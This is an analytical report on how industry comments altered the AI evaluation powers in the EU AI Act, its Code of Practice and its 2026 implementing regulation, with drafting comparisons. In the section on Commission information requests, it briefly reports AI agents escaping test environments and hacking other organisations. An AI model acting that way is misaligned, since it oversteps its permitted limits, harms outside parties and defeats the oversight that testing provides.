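# How industry comments have changed AI evaluation powers in rulemaking

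## What an evaluation power is and how a consultation can change it

An evaluation power is a public authority's legal right to test an AI model, or have it tested, and to obtain what is needed to do so. Governments have sought such powers mainly over frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains one of the most far-reaching of these powers, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

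Before a power of this kind becomes law, the people writing it usually publish a draft or a set of questions and invite comments. The companies it would bind reply, as do researchers, campaign groups and other businesses. The final text often differs from the draft, sometimes in the words a company objected to.

### Why authorities want to test models themselves

Developers test their own models before release and publish part of what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on this to letting companies grade their own homework. Outsiders can test too, but under individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom gets to read, and the developer has a large say over when a test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Time is often short. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one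 week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), while the EU's voluntary code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations.

Governments also have their own reasons to test models. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, their account of the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), that testing gives governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". By then the institute had tested 16 models with the developers' cooperation, which it had no legal right to require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its work covers areas critical to national security. A state body may know things about these areas that a company does not, and the think tank CEPA gives this access to security information as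 a reason for having national institutes.

There are reasons not to have the state do all the testing. Brundage and colleagues want a profession of private auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff. CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies will face overlapping and confusing tests. Some developers welcome outside testing in principle, so the debate with them is about its terms. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, for example, called it "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

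### The parts of an evaluation power

Those terms set what triggers the power, how much access it gives, who does the testing, what stays secret and what the consequences of refusal are.

The usual trigger is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in that category by decision, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps identify which models count as general-purpose.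 In the United States, a presidential order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the government has since revoked.

Rule-makers favour compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and data-centre operators can check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts both points but finds compute a poor guide to risk because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. The report recommends using compute at most as a low-effort first filter. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, also identifies a loophole. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times when used. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold.

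How much a test can find depends on the access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

| Depth | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with extras such as the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on the tester's own data |
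| White-box | See and change all internal states, and train the model further towards an objective of the tester's choosing |

Black-box access usually means access through an application programming interface (API), the kind of software interface that paying customers use. No sample of questions can cover everything people might type, so a black-box test can miss a dangerous capability. Deeper access reduces such misses but makes a leak more damaging. A tester who sees output probabilities can work out features of a model's design, and white-box access might in some cases allow someone to reconstruct the model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run and alter the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk through on-site testing, or by keeping the weights on their own servers and opening a special interface to the internals. They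 treat time and background information as separate from access to the model, since a tester can have plenty of one and too little of another.

The tester may be the authority's own staff, an expert the authority appoints, or a firm the developer hires. A third-party auditor, by contrast, checks whether a developer meets its duties or follows its own safety plan, and doesn't have to test the model.

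Secrecy rules bind anyone who is given access. The AI Act's *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. An authority may also want to keep its test questions secret from the developer, who could train the next model on them. The last part is sanctions, which include orders, market restrictions and fines, as well as the related deadlines and rights of defence.

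### Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act

Four articles of the AI Act put these parts together for general-purpose models. The Act's word for the developer is "provider".

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information needed to judge whether the provider complies. The provider must answer, and the Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request and name the fines for false or incomplete answers. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for its own tasks.

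Article 92 gives the European Commission the power to test these models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, may evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and may request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how evaluations run, which it did in July 2026.

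*Article 93* sets out the European Commission's remedies. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The European Commission can enforce its requests under these articles with fines, under *Article 101*. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer an information request, ignores a requested measure or denies access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.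 He also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Christoph describes the powers as escalating from documents to tests to measures. The text supports this order for compliance checks, but an investigation of systemic risk can start with a test. He also notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess them, so the office may rely on documents for some time.

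The Commission has begun with information requests, which it sent in October 2026 to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. It sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies by 6 December, and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

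Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents because of how it defines a general-purpose AI model. The definition, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

### How a few words change a clause

An invented clause shows how much can hang on such wording:

> The Authority may require a developer to give it the access to a frontier model that is necessary for a test, including access to the model weights.

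If a rule says the Authority "shall" demand access, rather than "may", the Authority has to demand it every time, even when it lacks the staff or sees no reason to. Access is compulsory for the developer only if the rule says the developer "shall" give it, since "may" would let the developer refuse. Article 92 has the usual combination, in which the AI Office "may" evaluate and the provider "shall" supply what the Office requests. If a company got that "shall" changed to "may", the Office could no longer compel providers to cooperate, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

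If a regulator can demand only "necessary" access, a developer can refuse to hand over the model's weights when API access is enough for the test. "Appropriate" would limit the regulator less, and removing the qualifier would limit it less still. The word's position also matters. In Article 91, "necessary" applies only to additional information, so a provider cannot use it to withhold documents that the Act requires it to keep.

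The word "including" makes clear that access covers weights, and it leaves the list open. Without the last six words of the clause, the two sides could dispute whether "access to a frontier model" covers weights at all. Replacing those words with "limited to an API" would settle the dispute in the developer's favor. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) instead uses the open-ended wording "may include but is not limited to".

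A condition at the start of the clause can narrow it without changing any of these words. If the clause begins "Where the developer's own documents are insufficient, the Authority may...", the Authority can test only when those documents are insufficient.

### How comments reach a text

In the United States, federal agencies make most rules by "notice and comment". The agency publishes its proposal, takes comments, typically for at least 30 days, and must then review them and respond to the significant ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that no statute fixes the length of the comment period, though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. Agencies do not simply count the comments for and against a proposal, and they may withdraw it,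 according to the Federal Register (2014), the government's official journal.

American courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, a doctrine that the US Department of Transportation (2024) explains in a memo for rule-writers. An agency that wants to depart further from its proposal needs a second round of comments. Trimming a proposed power at a commenter's request will usually meet this test more easily than adding a new one.

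The EU uses a different procedure for implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission writes under a law such as the AI Act. The Commission normally posts a draft online for four weeks of public feedback, then submits a text to a committee of member-state representatives. Unlike American agencies, it has no duty to answer comments in the act itself. For its code of practice on general-purpose AI, the EU had independent experts write successive drafts, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each.

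British governments tend to consult earlier. A ministry publishes a paper with proposals and numbered questions, often before drafting any legal text, so comments can affect whether a power exists at all. The ministry later publishes a response in which it summarizes the replies and announces what it will do. Australian governments consult in much the same way.

Companies comment on a bill by writing to legislators or to the governor who must sign it. Legislators can adopt an amendment without giving a written reason, and outsiders often see only the letters that someone chose to publish.

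Strictly, rulemaking is when an executive body writes binding rules under authority given by a legislature. The EU's 2026 regulation, the US reporting rule proposed in 2024, South Korea's decree and China's 2023 generative AI measures all fit this definition. The California and New York cases are legislation. The British and Australian proposals became neither rules nor legislation. The EU code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with a binding law. Leaving out the statutes would distort the comparison, because a legislature can remove an evaluation power before any agency can write a rule about it, and the same few companies comment on both bills and rules.

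### Comparing a draft with the final text

To trace the effect of comments, a researcher first compares the draft and final texts for each part of the power. Where something changed, the researcher looks for requests to change the same part in the same direction, ideally in similar words. Requests for the opposite matter as much, since a rule-maker who heard from both sides had a choice.

The next thing to check is the rule-maker's stated reason for the change, which is easiest to find in the United States, where agencies must respond to significant comments. That reason calls for some caution, because officials may prefer to give a technical explanation rather than a political one. The last thing to check is whether the change had another cause, such as a change of government, pressure from member states or a trading partner, a limit in the parent law, or a drafting error that someone would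 have caught anyway.

A match is evidence of influence and falls short of proof. Companies sometimes ask for what they know is coming, and officials sometimes draft broadly in order to have something to give away. The absence of a match proves little either, since a private meeting leaves no consultation response behind. (Political scientists have studied the influence of comments on other kinds of rules.)

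A proposed power can survive, be softened, be dropped or be widened, as the invented clause illustrates. The power survived if the final text gives the Authority the same reach, even in new wording. Lawmakers softened it if the Authority may now demand the weights only after API access has failed, or if the deadline is longer or the fine lower. They dropped it if no binding equivalent remains, whether they struck the clause, let the whole proposal lapse or left the matter to voluntary agreements. They widened it if the final clause also covers, say, internal versions that the developer never released. A single rule can have several of these outcomes, for example softer access and higher fines, so each part needs its own label.

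## The EU Code of Practice: outside testing through four drafts, 2024 to 2025

In the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice under the AI Act, signatories promise to let outsiders test models with systemic risk before and after release. The developer chooses the tester, and the code gives no authority the right to run the test itself, so this is not strictly an evaluation power. The Commission has that power under Article 92 of the Act. Even so, the testing duty can be traced almost clause by clause, because it went through three public drafts and a final text in under eight months, the drafters explained many of their changes in writing, and Microsoft's objections are on a public register.

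The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also held workshops for providers and met member state representatives.

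| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before release | "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Have "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | Assessments by "independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified" | Ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |
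| When a provider can do without | Left open | It can show that the model adds no risk and it has the expertise itself, or it finds no assessor | The model is "safely derived" or "similarly safe", or it finds no assessor | The model is "similarly safe", or it finds no evaluator |
| Search for a tester | None described | Effort in good faith | Best efforts, such as a public call of two weeks | Early efforts, such as a public call of 20 business days |
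| AI Office | Named as a possible tester | Named as a possible tester | May recognise assessors | No role in the testing |
| Access after release | "Sufficient" access, as one option | "Secure and non-restrictive" access to released models | API access, including to versions without some safeguards | Free access, including to written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |

### An open duty and its first exceptions

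The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories would ensure "sufficient" expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The measure listed no exceptions and did not define an appropriate evaluator. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* immediately pointed out that the AI Act did not yet provide for such external audits, and companies made the same argument for months afterward.

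The drafters knew the text was unfinished and printed questions for commenters beside it. They asked when outside assessment might be counterproductive or unnecessary, and how the code could allow for the immaturity of the testing industry. The drafters were therefore considering exceptions before any company had commented on the draft, and some version of them would probably have appeared even without companies' comments.

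Five weeks later, Measure 16.1 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a provider to use an outside assessor for a given risk if it could not provide enough evidence that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market. The provider also needed one if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national security information. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment, as long as it explained why in the Model Report, the safety document it sends to the AI Office for each model.

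The chairs explained their reasons in a note. Providers had told them that there were still too few outside assessors, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that Measure 16.1 could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". They feared that if a model could not go on sale until an outsider had examined it, the outsider would in effect decide whether it could be sold. Other commenters pressed for mandatory outside testing that was stricter than in the first draft.

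The companies got the exceptions and an assurance on pre-approval. The Model Report would be due only at deployment, and a provider could release a model despite disagreeing with its assessors, provided it recorded the disagreement. The advocates of mandatory testing kept a commitment that applied by default to models with new capabilities, and gained more detail on what a proper test needed, including time, computing resources and protection from retaliation. Between November and December, the duty became weaker but also specific enough for someone to check.

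Testing after release drew far less opposition. The chairs wrote that few respondents had objected to it, and they made the provisions for it more demanding. In Measure 16.2 they called for a "safe harbour" (a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith) and for "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models". Under the suggested performance indicators, providers would have granted access within 30 days of a request and let testers publish 60 days after notifying the company. Measure 10.9 included a commitment to work towards deeper (grey-box and white-box) access for more evaluators, subject to weighing the security risks.

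### Microsoft and the word "non-restrictive"

Microsoft's German subsidiary has put two papers about the code in the German parliament's lobby register. According to the entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the company sent them to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

Microsoft's February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft thought this went far beyond current practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict guidelines and confidentiality restrictions. It wanted the code to recognise other methods after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards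 for reporting flaws).

The European Commission's third draft, published in March 2025, dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access to deployed models". The chairs explained that the phrase had concerned stakeholders, so they had clarified that API access was enough and that providers could apply stricter criteria to researchers who wanted access to more sensitive versions of a model.

This is about as close a match as consultation records offer. A company objected to a particular phrase, and the drafters removed it and gave that objection as their reason. But this does not show that Microsoft's paper caused the change. The chairs referred only to "stakeholders", and the survey on the second draft had closed on 15 January, almost four weeks before the paper went to Berlin. Microsoft may have made the same point in the survey or at a provider workshop, and other companies may have too. The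 German ministry may also have passed the objection to the chairs, who met member-state representatives. The record is better evidence that companies in general influenced the draft than that this paper did.

Microsoft got only part of what it asked for in February. The chairs kept the time and computing budgets and added detail, with Measure II.4.11 suggesting that 20 business days could indicate enough time for most tests. The third draft also widened access after release in one respect. The second draft had covered deployed models, and Measure II.11.2 of the third added versions without certain safeguards, such as "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but have no training to refuse dangerous ones. Providers were to give researchers free credits to use them. For someone studying whether a model can help build a weapon, that may matter more than the lost adjective, because refusals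 hide what the model can do.

Other changes in March also followed company complaints, by the chairs' own account:

- Some stakeholders still thought there were too few mature evaluators, so the duty to test before release would start only on 2 November 2025.
- Some feared for their trade secrets, so a provider could turn away an evaluator who would not promise confidentiality, even if that left it with no evaluator at all.
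- Some disliked seeing the AI Office named as a possible evaluator. The chairs replied that they had never meant the Office necessarily to have a role before release, and that providers could choose their own assessor.

The last change matters most for the powers of public authorities. Under the first two drafts, the AI Office might have tested models by agreement before release. Later drafts dropped that possibility, which left Article 92 as the Office's route to running its own tests.

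But the third draft was tougher than the second on the main duty. It covered all the systemic risks a provider had identified, and it replaced the vague standard of "sufficient evidence" with a list of conditions that a model had to meet before its developer could skip outside assessment. For example, the model's benchmark scores had to be no higher than those of an earlier model, and it could have no additional capabilities. A provider that found no assessor now had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when it decided whether the risk was acceptable. The think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the draft made it harder for companies to exclude themselves, and the text supports that reading. The chairs weakened the duty in one respect, adding an exemption for "safely derived" models at the request of some stakeholders.

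### The argument from recital 114

In its second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment before and after release rather than require it.

The legal case against requiring external testing rested on recital 114 of the AI Act. Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that help people interpret its articles but create no duties. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but does not specify who must do the testing. Under recital 114, testing should take place "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Microsoft read this as leaving the choice to the provider, which would mean that a code requiring external testers exceeded the Act.

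It also argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few people outside the companies could assess these risks, and that nobody had established criteria for telling a valid external test from a poor one. Requiring such tests, it said, would use up limited safety resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes".

Microsoft then proposed that the code encourage outside assessment when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The second draft, from December, had similar conditions, but either added risk or missing expertise had been enough to trigger the duty. Microsoft's wording required both, and even then outside assessment would be voluntary. A large developer with a capable safety team would almost never have met the test. Elsewhere in the same paper, in a passage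 about risks that arise only once a model is part of a product, Microsoft asked for the removal of Measure II.11.1 altogether, which is hard to reconcile with its request to keep outside assessment as an encouraged option.

The argument from recital 114 establishes that the Act does not require external testing of every model. The chairs accepted this, and had defended the exceptions in the European Commission's second draft as consistent with their own interpretation of the recital. But the recital does not specify who decides when external testing is "appropriate". Its wording is compatible with both Microsoft's view that the provider decides and the chairs' view that a code could define the cases in advance.

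Microsoft's position on recitals was also a little awkward. In its February paper, Microsoft had complained that the draft's copyright rules treated recitals as enforceable obligations. In April, Microsoft itself relied on a recital, although to limit a duty rather than create one.

Signing the code is voluntary, which also weakens a signatory's complaint that it is being forced beyond the law, but I would not put much weight on this for a large developer. A provider that doesn't sign must still convince the Commission by other means that it complies, which makes signing attractive even to a company that dislikes some of the terms.

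Trade associations took a similar position. Twelve of them wrote an open letter calling the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and saying it required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. After the final text appeared, the software industry association BSA praised its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) also found the final text simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still complained that the testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded.

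### What changed between March and July

The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* kept outside testing as a commitment, so Microsoft's main request failed, but several details changed in the companies' favor.

The "similarly safe" exception became easier to use. Under the March draft, a model lost the exception if it had any new risk scenario or any additional capability. Under the July version, only "materially" different scenarios counted, and a provider could disregard small gains in capability that did not materially raise the risk. The cut-off date for older comparison models also moved from 2 May 2025 to the chapter's publication in July, late enough to include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in late May.

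The final code also gave outside evaluators less to do. The third draft had called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the final duty covers only model evaluations. This leaves the provider to judge how much danger follows from the capabilities that an outside evaluator finds.

Microsoft had asked the drafters to drop their emphasis on grey-box and white-box access, and they removed both terms. Much of the substance stayed, since the final list includes activations and gradients, which a tester can see only with access to the model's internals. The list omits full access to the weights, which the March draft had mentioned in defining white-box access. The required qualifications for test teams, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, became "indicative", which is close to what Microsoft wanted.

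Some changes went against the companies. The drafters removed the instruction to give testers the lowest level of access sufficient for a rigorous test, and they lengthened the example of an adequate public search for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days. They also removed the November start date from the provision, but this made little difference to providers because the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on these models until August 2026.

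### How the final rule works

A provider first identifies its model's systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it runs its own evaluations, and under Appendix 3.5 it must also have independent external evaluators run some. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially or operationally and reaches its own conclusions. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, testing experience and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets before they can see any.

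A provider can skip outside evaluation under the "similarly safe" exception, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the candidates it identifies. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often providers can use this second exception depends on the supply of evaluators. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. If that happens and the threshold stays the same, failed searches could become common.

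Once an evaluator is in place, Appendix 3.4 governs what it gets. The provider must give "adequate" access, including the following "as appropriate":

- activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes an input;
- gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights would alter its behaviour;
- logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word;
- chains of thought, the model's written reasoning;
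- the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate", as used in "as appropriate", to mean suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider that withholds gradients should therefore be able to argue that the test does not need them, and inconvenience alone would be a poor reason. The glossary also treats a list introduced by "including" as a minimum, although BSA later used the code as an upper limit on access. Providers must still weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect against them.

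Evaluators must also have time to design, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A provider that allows less time would have to explain why it was enough, but would not automatically be in breach. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which helps keep test questions out of the next model's training data.

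After a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may offer this access through an API, on its premises or on its own hardware. It normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe" exception also applies to this requirement, which it did not in the March draft.

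### A worked example of "similarly safe"

Suppose a company released Model A in the EU in June 2025. Model A can serve as the "safe reference model", because it was on the market before the chapter appeared, the company knows its own model well, and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A year later the company has three new models. The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
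|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 80 | 79 | 80 | 91 |
| Cyber-attack tasks | 40 | 40 | 55 | 58 |
| Biological weapons knowledge | 50 | 49 | 50 | 63 |

Model B is a cheaper version of Model A with the same safeguards. It scores no higher than A on anything, and the company foresees no materially different way people could misuse it. Model B therefore qualifies, so the company can release it without outside testing.

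Model C has had extra training in computer security, so it does not qualify for the exception for cyber offence. It can still qualify for biological weapons, because the exception applies to each risk separately. Outside evaluators must therefore test the model for cyber offence, but the company can test for biological weapons risk on its own.

Model D, the new flagship, has a much higher general score than Model A. General capability counts in the comparison for every risk, so D needs outside evaluators for all of them. Most new flagships will probably need them too, so the exception mainly helps smaller and cheaper models.

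A model that scores 82 where Model A scores 80 would be the difficult case. The company may ignore a "minor" increase that does not materially raise the risk, but the chapter sets no numerical threshold for "minor". The company judges this itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and must keep records of its key decisions for the AI Office. If Model A later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the testing it skipped.

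### Did companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, published a report on the code in spring 2025. They concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The Commission denied that companies had privileged access.

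On procedure, the drafts give the two groups some support. They list workshops for providers, led by the chairs, separately from the surveys and working groups open to a wider range of participants. Article 56 of the AI Act partly explains this. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process". Providers also know things about their models that drafters need, but the workshops still gave providers an advantage by adding an extra channel.

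It is less clear whether the advantage changed the outcome. The companies' largest request on outside testing was to make it optional, and they did not get it. They had more success with details such as the wording on access, the AI Office's role and the test for similarity. This could be because the drafters had settled on a duty and were willing to negotiate its details. Company pressure could also have kept a stricter duty from being drafted at all, and the published drafts cannot rule that out.

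### Who signed, and what has followed

MLex reported in *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* that Microsoft had signed, although the code still contained the duty the company had wanted to make optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Foo (2025) reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* that Meta had refused. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the scope of the Act, the same objection Microsoft had raised before signing.

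AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the outside-testing requirement as an answer to long-standing concerns about companies. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well signatories have complied with it, because full Model Reports go to the AI Office and providers must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They do not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe" model.

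Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months after signing the code, and outside testing of the model lasted one week. This suggests a gap between the code and practice, but it does not prove a breach, since the code gives its longer testing period only as an example and Anthropic may have had grounds for an exception.

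## The EU's 2026 rules on access to models and the choice of outside experts

Under the Code of Practice, the developer chooses the outside tester. To run its own tests, the European Commission has to use Article 92 of the AI Act. The Act left two details to an implementing act: how far access may go beyond APIs and source code, and how the Commission should pick its independent experts.

Work on that act had begun by late 2025. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials would discuss it on 15 December. The Commission published a draft (Ares(2026)2709234) on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April, and adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight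 days after the Commission's power to test models began to apply. Articles 2 to 4 cover access and experts, and most of the rest covers proceedings that can end in a fine.

### Who commented, and what changed

Two trade associations objected to much of the draft. One was BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Its paper comes close to a developer's own comment, though it may not match every member's view. The other was CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies and set out its objections in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

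Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He welcomed the access powers and wanted stricter rules for experts. In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation*, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) gave the view of people who use these models in insurance and pensions. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, commented on the day the draft appeared, according to PPC Land (2026).

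The table compares the July text with the March clauses as PPC Land, the commenters and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported them. The last column shows how the Commission's power changed, so a new safeguard for providers counts as softening.

| Part | Draft, March 2026 | Regulation, July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an access decision (Art. 2) | "technical means, components, and conditions" | Adds tools and a time limit, and allows minimum performance requirements | Widened |
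| Link to the purpose of the test (Art. 2) | None stated | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Softened |
| APIs, internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure (Art. 2) | Listed | Listed | Survived |
| The model's state (Art. 2) | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | Inspect and modify the state "during interaction with the model" | Survived |
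| Employee-level access (Art. 2) | "all levels of access granted to employees" | Access "is not limited to" those levels | Widened |
| Provider's logs (Art. 2) | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to "disable" them | Softened slightly |
| How the provider must give access (Art. 2) | In a "timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay, on time, and without constraints that "materially impede" the test | Widened |
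| Independence of experts (Art. 3) | Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts over 12 months | Adds earlier appointments by the Commission, contracts over "at least" 12 months and a declaration of interest | Softened |
| Provider's say over experts (Art. 3) | None | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" | Softened |
| Ending an appointment (Art. 3) | No rule reported | Commission may end it on three grounds | Softened |
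| Selection (Art. 4) | Open procedure, direct choice from the scientific panel, or a procedure under the EU's financial regulation | Call for interest, with an optional standing list; the other two routes remain | Survived, with a faster route |

The Commission very probably added the minimum performance requirements and the ban on impeding constraints after the consultation. Neither news account mentions these provisions, and the trade associations didn't object to them even though they went through Article 2 phrase by phrase.

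The European Commission gives few clues in the final text to why it made these changes. In the first recital, it says it must specify the means of access to increase legal certainty and ensure proportionality, but it does not mention the feedback. The sixth recital records that the committee of member state representatives gave its opinion, so some changes may have come from national governments. Others may have come from inside the AI Office. Several officials there have argued publicly that evaluations should be informative without burdening developers excessively, as MLex reported in *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article*.

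### What the Commission may ask for

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and to treat access to a model as a last resort when documents are not enough. BSA wanted source code, weights and employee-level access removed from the draft, and wanted testers to be able to inspect a model's state but not modify it. The regulation still includes all of these items.

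BSA asked the Commission to remove source code from its regulation, arguing that access to it adds nothing to an evaluation and could leak proprietary information to competitors. Removing it would have changed little, because Article 92 of the AI Act itself covers source code, so the Commission would still have had the power to request it.

Industry had a better legal case on weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, which Article 92 does not mention. An implementing act cannot give the Commission powers that the parent law does not allow. Uuk defended the list by reading the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" as open-ended, with source code as one example of what it covers. Uuk also thought that spelling out the means would prevent long court battles over them. But the list might also lead to a court case, since a provider that refuses to open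 its weights could ask the EU's courts whether the Commission has gone beyond the Act.

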